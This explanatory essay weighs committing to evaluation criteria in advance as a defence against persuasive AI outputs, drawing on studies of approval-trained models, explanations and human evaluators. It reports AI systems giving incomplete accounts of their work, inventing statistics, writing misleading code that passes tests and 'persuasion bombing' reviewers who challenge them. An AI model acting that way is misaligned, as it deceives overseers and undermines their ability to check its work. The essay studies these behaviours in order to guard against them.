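# Committing to evaluation criteria before seeing AI outputs as a defence against persuasion

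## What does it mean to fix criteria before seeing an AI's output?

In the review of AI work, precommitment means deciding what an output must achieve before looking at it. The reviewer, or evaluator, who will decide whether to accept the output first writes down the criteria (what to check), the weights (how much each check counts) and the pass mark (the total score needed for acceptance). A rubric is a written list of such criteria with instructions for scoring each one. Precommitment is meant to protect the reviewer from persuasive but bad work, and from their own wish to accept it.

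Suppose a reviewer at a payments company asks an AI agent whether a new fraud filter works better than the old one. Overnight, the agent writes a twenty-page report with clean charts and a summary recommending the new filter. In a closing section, it addresses likely objections, including that the comparison uses only one month of data, and confidently argues that one month is plenty. The reviewer has until noon to accept the report or send it back.

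This case is invented, but real AI outputs have had similar problems. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes outputs from two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that listed everything the AI had done, sometimes with neat checkmarks, but barely mentioned the parts it had skipped, which tended to be the harder ones, where failure would have been visible. The essay was based on unusually difficult tasks and said the problem would probably shrink within a year, except on work that is very hard to check. Finished research papers can be just as unreliable. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an evaluation by Beel and colleagues of the AI Scientist, Sakana's automated research system, which found wrong or invented numbers in four of the system's seven manuscripts.

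### Persuasion and motivated acceptance

Persuasion here means a change in the reviewer's verdict caused by how the AI presents or argues for its output, rather than by the output's quality. The reviewer is persuaded in this sense if they accept the report because of its closing section but would have rejected the same analysis presented as bare tables.

The word "persuasion" usually covers more than it does here. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates manipulation, which deliberately subverts honesty and a person's autonomy, from rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction and notes that researchers disagree about how to apply it in practice. The narrower definition avoids that dispute because it doesn't depend on what the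 AI intended. The reviewer's approval is due to quality if the closing section points to a check on page 14 that settles the objection, and to presentation if the section only makes one month of data sound like a lot.

Motivated acceptance starts with the reviewer, who wants the report to be good, for example because the launch is on Monday, and so accepts it and then finds reasons to justify doing so. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the psychological research, argued that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a justification that would convince a dispassionate observer, searching their memory for beliefs and rules that support it. If they can't find enough support, they often give up the conclusion. If they can, they still feel objective, because they don't notice that their search was one-sided.

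Either can happen without the other. A reviewer with no stake in the launch can fall for an invented statistic, and one with a large stake can approve a table of numbers without proper scrutiny even when no argument comes with it. The combination may be worse than either alone because, on Kunda's account, the need for a respectable justification restrains wishful people, and a report that includes its own defence gives them one.

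### What a reviewer can change after looking

Say the reviewer scores reports from 0 to 10 on clarity and on evidence, and accepts any report with a weighted average of at least 7. The fraud report gets 9 for clarity and 4 for evidence. With weights of 30% for clarity and 70% for evidence, the total is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5, and the report fails. With the weights swapped, the total is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, and the report passes. In both cases, the reviewer thinks the report is very clear but poorly supported. The report passes whenever clarity counts for 60% or more, and a reviewer who never wrote the weights down could raise the weight on clarity to that level while sincerely believing that nothing had changed.

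Weights are one of four things a reviewer can change after seeing the output. The reviewer can also change the criteria. Dropping evidence, on the grounds that this is only a preliminary report, raises the total to 9. The third is the pass mark, and a total of 5.5 is enough if the reviewer decides that 5 will do for a first draft. The fourth is the reviewer's judgement of how well the output does on each criterion. If the closing section persuades the reviewer to raise the evidence score from 4 to 7, the total becomes 7.6 and the report passes, even with the strict weights and the pass mark of 7.

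Precommitment fixes the criteria, the weights and the pass mark, but reviewers still have to score the output after reading it. It should therefore help a good deal if persuasion and wishful thinking mostly lead reviewers to excuse faults they have noticed, but much less if they mostly make weak evidence look strong, because the scores themselves will then be wrong.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that some reviewers flagged concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance. They seem to have read the paper well but gave too little weight to the faults they found. A rule written beforehand that any serious integrity problem means rejection would have changed those verdicts.

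*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the opposite difficulty. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about using AI agents to research the safety of later AI systems. It describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of an AI's honesty reveals about its behaviour after release. A reviewer can put "relevance of the test" in the rubric, give it 40% of the weight, and still misjudge it every time. The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, but the argument applies directly to the judgements reviewers must still make after fixing their criteria.

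Criteria drift is a change in an evaluator's criteria that comes from looking at outputs. It is not always a failing, because reviewers often learn from an output what they should have been checking. A strict precommitment blocks these useful changes as well as changes made to excuse an output.

### Choosing the criterion afterwards

The fraud report is a single case, but a simple calculation shows how much freedom over the criteria could matter across many. Suppose a bad output has a 20% chance of satisfying any one plausible criterion. A reviewer who names one criterion in advance will accept 20% of bad outputs. A reviewer who looks first and then settles on whichever of five criteria the output meets will accept about 67%, because a bad output misses all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For *k* criteria, each with probability *p*, the chance of satisfying at least one is 1 − (1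 − *p*)ᵏ. The second reviewer accepts more than three times as many bad outputs, even though every criterion is reasonable and the reviewer applies each one correctly.

The formula assumes that the criteria are independent, so that meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting another, but real criteria overlap. If all five were always met or missed together, the chance of meeting at least one would stay at 20%. If meeting one made meeting another less likely, as with brevity and thoroughness, that chance could go above 67%.

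*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured the effect of overlap in a related problem, where researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data. It simulated researchers looking for an effect that does not exist. One test at the usual threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time. When the researchers had two moderately correlated outcome measures and could report either one or their average, the rate rose to 9.5%. Three independent tests would have given about 14%, so overlap reduced the problem, but the rate still nearly doubled. Adding flexibility about sample size, control variables and which experimental conditions to report raised it to 60.7%. The paper blames ambiguity about the right choice together with the desire for a result, neither of which requires dishonesty.

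Those simulated researchers had to search for the analysis that worked, whereas an AI arguing for its own output can point the reviewer straight to the criterion that the output satisfies.

Overlap between criteria weakens the check when a reviewer requires an output to meet all five. Suppose a bad output has a one-in-five chance of passing each criterion. If the criteria were independent, it would pass all five about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵). If they all depended on the same surface quality, such as fluent prose, it would pass one time in five. Bowkis and colleagues similarly warn that ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe can look like overwhelming evidence when all ten rest on the same assumption.

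### Sensitivity and leniency

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that evaluators accept. The rate alone doesn't show why they accept them. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty, separates two causes. Sensitivity is how well an evaluator tells good outputs from bad ones, and leniency is how readily the evaluator accepts outputs. The invented figures below show one reviewer judging 50 good and 50 bad reports, and then two ways that reviewer could get worse.

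| | Good accepted | Good rejected | Bad accepted | Bad rejected | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| More lenient | 46 | 4 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Less sensitive | 31 | 19 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The false acceptance rate rises to 50% whether the reviewer becomes more lenient or less sensitive. The two cases differ only in the share of good reports accepted, which rises with leniency and falls with the loss of sensitivity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and leniency, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of good outputs accepted, *F* is the false acceptance rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower *c* means a more lenient reviewer. At the start, *d′* is about 1.4 and *c* is about −0.2. Greater leniency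 lowers *c* to −0.7 without changing *d′*, while the loss of sensitivity lowers *d′* to 0.3 without changing *c*.

Fixing a pass mark in advance seems to be a remedy for leniency. The effect of precommitment on sensitivity is harder to predict. It might help if giving evidence a heavy weight keeps the reviewer's attention on the evidence rather than the polish, but it can't do much for a reviewer who examines the evidence closely and still misses the flaw.

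Research on false news uses the same distinction. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists three reasons why people accept falsehoods: they can't tell true from false, they have a low threshold for believing things in general, or they are biased towards whatever suits their own side. The last resembles motivated acceptance. Sensitivity and leniency can also change independently. In the experiment in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurried participants judged 69.6% of headlines correctly, against 72.7% for those with more time. They were worse at telling true from false but no more inclined to answer "true". A reviewer working to a deadline might lose sensitivity in the same way, and a stricter pass mark would not restore it.

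False acceptance rates from different studies rarely measure quite the same thing. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, counts acceptance of wrong AI advice only when the person initially disagreed with the AI, so every acceptance it counts is a change of mind.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. This rewards whatever evaluators like, including correctness when they can recognise it, but also a confident tone or agreement with their own views.

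Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes an unwanted feature more common. Let *g* be 1 if an output has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let *r* be the learned reward. Under light training of strength *β*, the feature's frequency changes by roughly *β* × Cov(*g*, *r*), where the covariance is taken over the model's outputs before training. The feature therefore becomes more common if outputs with it earn more reward on average than outputs without it. The paper focuses on agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the result holds for any feature, which could include a persuasive closing section. Having a model draft many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward favours the same features, even if the model isn't trained on that reward.

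An early experiment found this happening with real evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training on approval, the models won approval 6 to 14 percentage points more often but were hardly more correct. On the programs, the false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests the approval signal was the cause. The models were tiny by today's standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the incentive remains. Bowkis and colleagues conclude from it that the errors left after such training will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

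### Direct evidence and analogies

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to set their criteria before or after seeing AI output. The direct evidence consists of experiments in which people or AI judges (language models used to score other models' outputs) are given AI answers and arguments. These experiments can show that AI arguments sway evaluators and by how much, but most provide no evidence about when the evaluators chose their standards.

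The evidence on when to fix criteria comes from other fields, by analogy. Scientists preregister studies by filing a time-stamped plan before they see the data. Behavioural economists study commitment devices, which people use to restrict or penalise their own later choices. Employers have tried settling the interview questions and scoring before they meet the candidates. Each case differs from the reviewer's in a way that could matter. The data a scientist analyses aren't written to persuade. People who use commitment devices usually know what tempts them, such as cigarettes, whereas a reviewer taken in by a report doesn't feel tempted. Hiring is perhaps the closest match because candidates do plead their own case, but they haven't been trained on thousands of interviewers' past verdicts.

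Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people learned that they would have to justify their judgements to others. This made them less prone to several biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever they read first, but only if they learned it before they saw the information. Learning it afterwards, but before making the judgement, had no effect. Kunda concluded that the wish to be accurate works by changing how people take information in. If the same holds for criteria, setting them early might also improve how reviewers read, because they would know what to look for. However, Tetlock's participants set no criteria, and the evidence they judged, which in one experiment came from a simulated murder trial, did not come from an AI with a stake in the verdict.

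## How easily do AI outputs sway the people who judge them?

In three experiments that counted wrong AI outputs separately, people accepted between about 30% and 70% of them. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday reviewing, because the experimenters chose hard tasks and made sure that many of the outputs were wrong. The differences between groups are more useful, since they show that a better argument or an explanation sometimes raises acceptance a lot and sometimes hardly at all.

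### Answers trained to win approval

The largest rises come from the 2024 experiment on models trained on human approval. Besides the programming task, Wen and colleagues ran a reading task with 35 experienced readers hired online. Each reader saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a question with two possible answers, and a model's answer with an argument for it. Readers had three minutes, far too little time to read the whole passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, and could write and run their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements, and did not know whether an output came from before or after the approval training.

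The researchers trained the reading model with two stand-ins for human approval. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from chatbot users' general preferences between answers. The false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming, but these are percentage points, and the relative increases were between 50% and 62%. After training with the first stand-in, readers misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

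People judging programs made more mistakes on those written after the training, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more tests. A lack of effort therefore doesn't explain the mistakes, but the evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest other reasons. On the reading task, the trained model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and it contradicted itself less. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass all three to five tests. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

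There is now serious doubt about whether ordinary training would produce such outputs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model that answered questions about stories had trained on versions cut to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions for them and judged that 86–88% of the cut ones lacked the information needed to answer. The model that scored the answers during training never saw the stories. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

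Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups, using a newer model, full stories and several other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the original pattern, in which the training score climbed while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but the original pattern did not return, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation. They also found that the original training had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a tight length limit might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled with.

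These criticisms concern how the misleading outputs came about. The human evaluators had the full passages and still accepted far more wrong answers after the training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. The experiment is still good evidence that people under time pressure will accept polished wrong answers. It is much weaker evidence that approval training normally produces such answers, since the cause may have been a scoring model that could not check them. The critics accept that the incentive to mislead is real, and say it has led to misleading outputs in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

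### Explanations beside the answer

Many AI products show some account of how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such accounts help people who can't check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five groups, and showed each person eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the AI's eight answers were right. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw one of the following:

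- the reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates on its way to an answer
- a summary of the trace
- an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards
- arguments both for and against the answer

Each correct judgement earned 25 cents.

The paper's abstract concludes that traces and after-the-fact arguments persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness", but its figures support this only weakly. People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58.0% when they also saw an argument for it, and 54.0% when they saw the trace. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than roughly 14 percentage points could easily be chance. Acceptance of right answers rose by about that much, from 60.4% to 74.0% with the argument and 75.0% with the trace. The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers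 that were wrong, and this was highest, at 47.3%, in the group with no explanation. People shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, 46.9%, which is promising but could also be chance.

People judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they rated the reasoning trace as helpful, compared with 66.7% when they rated it as unhelpful. They also accepted more of the answers whose traces they found helpful (86.7% versus 35.6%). It is unclear from the ratings whether a convincing trace led people to accept the answer, or whether people who had already accepted the answer then thought better of the trace.

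If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should do more harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants read a short table of facts about a person and decided either whether that person earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, right about 70% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

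The researchers had preregistered the predictions that stronger persuasion would make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately. Neither prediction held. Accuracy was much the same in all four conditions, and only the neutral explanation clearly increased how often people followed the AI. The increase with mild persuasion fell just short of statistical significance, and following tapered off with extreme persuasion, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra following came on cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. A reviewer who watches for sales talk could therefore miss the influence of a neutral explanation, which had the larger effect here.

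In a fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026), explanations did no detectable harm. The 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and a certainty score. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and all of them could open two source documents on the same screen.

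People used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% with neither. These differences could be due to chance. The experiment would probably have detected a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Some participants said they could spot mistakes by comparing the explanations with the documents.

The table compares this experiment with the one on exam problems. The figures for sensitivity (*d′*) and leniency (*c*, where lower means more lenient) are approximate because they come from each group's overall percentages.

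| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
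| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents and reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The fact-checkers were much better at telling right from wrong, and explanations barely affected how well they did this. An obvious possible reason is that they had the evidence in front of them. But exam problems and news claims are different tasks, and every fact-checker had the documents, so the results don't show how well they would have done without them.

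Convenience probably mattered too. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were behind external links, and between 10% and 28% of people clicked on them. Explanations also seem to have reduced checking. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. Less checking did no visible harm when each claim had only two documents. If a reviewer at the payments company had to check a month of transactions in another system, they might skip more of the checking and make more mistakes as a result.

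### When the reviewer objects

In all these experiments, people could read the AI's case but couldn't question it. In practice, reviewers who doubt a report will often ask the AI to justify it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happens when they do, using records of Boston Consulting Group consultants who worked with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in.

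Published accounts give different sizes for the study. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output and a total of 4,339 prompts. That article comes from the MIT Sloan School of Management, where one of the researchers works. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a second-hand summary, also gives 244 and counts 132 attempts at validation. These figures would be consistent if 244 consultants used the model and 72 of them tried to validate its output, 132 times in all.

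According to Walsh, the model's replies escalated in three stages. When a consultant challenged its recommendation, the model first defended it with a flood of statistics and other information. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they still had doubts, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and attempts at rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

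Downes (2026), a writer on learning and technology, is unconvinced, because he considers the 2023 model dated and doubts that the task has a correct answer. He adds that, as a business student, he might also defend his approach against a professor's expert judgement. The brand task may have a correct answer, since it appears to come from a larger experiment in which graders marked recommendations as right or wrong. His point about defending an answer is harder to dismiss. When the AI is right, a reviewer who asks for justification wants more evidence, and a model that backed down at every challenge would be no more informative.

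It therefore matters whether the model defends its wrong answers as forcefully as its right ones. If it does, reviewers can't use the strength of the defence to judge whether an answer is right, and asking more questions only produces more text supporting it. Randazzo's interpretation is that people end up persuaded or simply worn down, but a record of the model's tactics can't establish how often either happened. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. A later section covers tests of defences against persuasion, including warnings and designs that make people answer first.

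### Arguing about policy

The evidence on whether current AI can change people's minds in conversation is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

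The AI shifted ratings by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. It also beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, people gave an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation with the AI than after one with a professional canvasser.

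The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human message length and speed, and compared it with debaters they had coached using the AI that had beaten them. The AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points without the limits and by 0.0 points with them (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

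Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. These are correlations, and the limits on the AI changed length and speed together, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of adding claims. Still, a twenty-page report delivers dozens of claims without any conversation. If its reader has time to check only five, the rest may add to the impression of a strong case.

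Changing someone's view of a policy is nevertheless different from getting a piece of work approved. No fact settles whether a policy is right, so a person who moves 14 points towards it hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and the experiments can't produce a false acceptance rate. A reviewer's question often has a correct answer, which they can look for by rerunning the code or examining the data. A reviewer also has to accept or reject the work, so a small shift in their opinion matters only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance. The nearest equivalent in the policy experiments is the share of initial opponents who ended up in favour, which was 48% after talking to the AI and 24–34% after talking to the groups of humans.

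Reviewers, however, may decide before the persuasion fades. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters for a political campaign, whose effect must last until people vote, but a reviewer may approve an AI's report minutes after reading it.

### Moved standards and misread facts

Committing to criteria in advance does more to stop people from excusing faults than from missing them, so it matters which of the two led people to accept bad outputs in these experiments.

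In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators seem to have erred mainly by misreading the facts. The experimenters set the standard, which was whether the answer was right or the program worked, and paid people to apply it. Readers who accepted wrong answers had often believed invented or selective evidence. Evaluators of programs had some freedom to decide how many tests were enough, but they ran slightly more tests on the misleading programs, so they don't seem to have relaxed the standard.

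In the table, people who saw an argument for the answer, or the reasoning trace, were more lenient than those who saw only the answer. They may have lowered their pass mark, or the explanation may have made every answer look better, since either would produce these results. Suppose one reviewer lowers the pass mark from 7 to 6.5, while another keeps it at 7 but adds half a point to every score. They will accept exactly the same outputs, and so have the same *d′* and *c*. Committing to a pass mark of 7 would prevent only the first reviewer's change. The results from Marusich and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way, although the extra following of wrong predictions hints that people were also worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

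The policy conversations probably affected both people's reading of the facts and their standards. People who failed to notice false claims misread the facts. But a view on policy also depends on how much someone cares about, say, cost or fairness, and an argument can change those priorities without misleading anyone. In the fact-checking experiment, neither people's standards nor their reading of the facts changed detectably with the explanation.

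The clearest attempt to change an evaluator's standard is in the consultants' conversations with the model. Walsh reports that when consultants challenged the model, its replies sometimes included an apology for an error but described the error as minor. A consultant who accepted that description would know about the error but give it less weight, which a rule set in advance could prevent. The conversations do not show that these replies changed the consultants' judgements.

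None of these experiments shows that an AI's argument changed an evaluator's standard, while at least one shows people misreading the facts. This is a reason to expect less from precommitment as a defence against persuasion, though not a strong one, because nobody measured standards separately. An experiment could do so by asking evaluators for their weights, their pass mark and a score on each criterion before and after they read the AI's case.

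The experiments also barely test reviewers who want the output to pass, as someone with a launch a few days away would. Except perhaps for the consultants, who had a recommendation to deliver, the participants had no reason to want a bad output to pass, and in two of the experiments they earned more by catching it.

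## Do people change their standards to fit what they want to accept?

In a well-known set of hiring experiments from 2005, people changed their standards to fit what they wanted to accept, and committing to the criteria in advance stopped them. But the experiments were small, and a later team that repeated one of them with many more people did not find the original bias. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment that tested commitment.

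The hiring experiments are about motivated reasoning, which *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines as being more likely to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. Kunda argued that people who want a particular conclusion still need a justification they could defend, and flexible criteria make one easy to find. An employer who prefers one of two applicants can decide that the job requires that applicant's strengths, without misstating any fact about either of them.

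### Choosing a police chief

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) asked people to assess an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or educated, and either a man or a woman. Evaluators answered how strong the applicant was on each quality, how important each quality was to success in the job, and whether to hire the applicant, according to a set of University of California slides on hiring, *empirically based search practices*.

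The experiment asked evaluators to rate the strength and importance of credentials separately, so unlike the experiments with AI outputs, it could show whether they misjudged an applicant or changed their standards. An evaluator who thinks of women as gentle might see a streetwise woman as less tough than a man with the same record, or might agree that she is tough but decide that a police chief needs an education more. Evaluators rated men's and women's credentials as equally strong, but gave more importance to whichever qualities the male applicant had.

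A second experiment used a job that people associate with women, a professorship in women's studies. This time the criteria shifted in favour of women. Evaluators were therefore fitting the job description to the kind of person they already had in mind for it, rather than simply overvaluing men's credentials in general.

The evaluators who shifted their criteria most in favour of men also considered themselves more objective. In a 2007 follow-up, Uhlmann and Cohen found that prompting people to feel objective made them rely more on their sexist beliefs. If that is right, a reviewer's confidence in their own fairness is poor evidence that their standards have stayed the same.

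In the third of the 2005 experiments, some evaluators committed to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. Committing only stopped them from choosing the criteria afterwards; it did not change their views about men and women. Uhlmann and Cohen concluded that shifting the criteria helps to cause discrimination and is not just an excuse people make after they have decided. This is the closest experimental support for precommitment as a defence against motivated acceptance.

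### Reasons that people believe themselves

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found the same habit in six studies of hiring and college admissions, some about gender and some about race. Participants justified biased choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, relative to those of the competitors. Some participants favoured their own group and others favoured a different one, so the habit doesn't depend on one particular prejudice. Norton and colleagues call this specious reasoning "casuistry", and argue that it lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

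Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that people's justifications arose naturally while they were evaluating the candidates, and weren't only strategic or added afterwards. This timing matters because an employer who asks for more careful explanations might discourage people from choosing a candidate first and then making up reasons for an audience, but may have less effect on justifications that form during the evaluation.

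A reviewer who had shifted their standards in this way could therefore write a detailed and sincere account of why they accepted an AI's report, and nothing in it would look wrong. Comparing the account with criteria set before the review would at least reveal that the standards had changed.

### What happened when researchers tried again

Uhlmann later retested the hiring findings with a larger team in *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020). They combined materials from the first police chief experiment and one of the 2007 experiments, used a large sample, and registered their predictions in advance. They report effects as *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations (not the sensitivity measure *d′*). Positive values mean a preference for male applicants.

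| Original finding | Result in the repeat by Tierney and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Evaluators prefer men for police chief (2005) | Male evaluators preferred women (*d* = −0.128), and female evaluators had almost no preference (*d* = 0.018) |
| Criteria shift towards the male applicant's credentials (2005) | The applicant's gender had no overall effect on criteria |
| Evaluators who feel objective shift criteria in favour of men (2005) | Evaluators who felt objective shifted criteria in favour of women |
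| Prompting people to feel objective increases bias against women (2007) | It made male evaluators more favourable to women |
| Committing to criteria removes the bias (2005) | Not tested |

Before the results were known, 184 of 194 researchers wrongly predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against the female applicants. Tierney and colleagues suggest that attitudes may have changed since 2005, or that people who take part in many studies now recognise this kind of test and overcorrect to avoid looking sexist. The original results may also have been flukes, since they came from small samples.

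In the third row of the table, the criteria still moved, but in the opposite direction. Perhaps people do bend criteria towards the applicant they prefer, and their preference changed between 2005 and 2020. If so, the general mechanism would still hold. But this explanation relies on one subgroup and a correlation, and the direct evidence for shifting criteria, in the second row, did not reappear.

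The commitment result is harder to assess because the replication did not test it. It also needed a larger sample than the other results. To show that evaluators are biased, researchers compare two groups, one judging men and one judging women. With *N* people in total, the standard error of that comparison is about 2/√*N* standard deviations. To show that commitment removes the bias, they must compare the bias among people who committed with the bias among people who did not. This takes four groups, which doubles the standard error to about 4/√*N* for the same *N*.

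With 100 people, the uncertainty is 0.2 standard deviations in the simple comparison and 0.4 in the other. A bias of half a standard deviation would be two and a half times the uncertainty in the simple comparison, which is fairly convincing. Removing that bias completely would be an effect of the same size, but only one and a quarter times the uncertainty in the other comparison, and chance could easily produce that. The other comparison would need 400 people to be as precise as the simple one is with 100.

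The claim that committing to criteria eliminates discrimination in hiring therefore rests on one small experiment from 2005. That is weak support for advice that appears in training material for employers, and even weaker support for using the same method to review AI outputs.

### Committing before the results are known

Research on how people judge scientific studies provides better evidence for commitment. In the final experiment of *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) asked people about research comparing home care with day care for young children. Some of the studies used random assignment, in which chance decides which kind of care each child receives. The rest used statistical matching, which compares children who are alike in other ways.

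One group of participants said which method they considered more valid before learning what the studies had found. The others gave their views afterwards, and tended to reject the methods of studies whose results contradicted what they already believed. Those who committed first showed no such tendency, and they changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. Ebersole had predicted the effect of commitment in advance, and the sample was large, so this result deserves more weight than the one from the police chief experiments.

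However, the task was simpler than reviewing a report. Participants chose between two methods, and once they had named one, they had little room to reinterpret their choice. A reviewer whose rubric asks for "adequate evidence" could keep the wording and still change what counts as adequate. The experiment also measured whether people's judgements followed their earlier beliefs, not whether the judgements were right. Someone who committed to the worse method and applied it consistently could make more mistakes than before.

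Ebersole's other experiments suggest why relying on memory may be unwise. People stated how well they expected to do on a hard anagram test, either before or after taking it. Those who answered afterwards gave predictions closer to their actual scores, so their results surprised them less, and they revised their view of their own verbal ability less. Similarly, reviewers who try to recall what they expected of a report after reading it may sincerely remember a standard close to whatever the report achieved.

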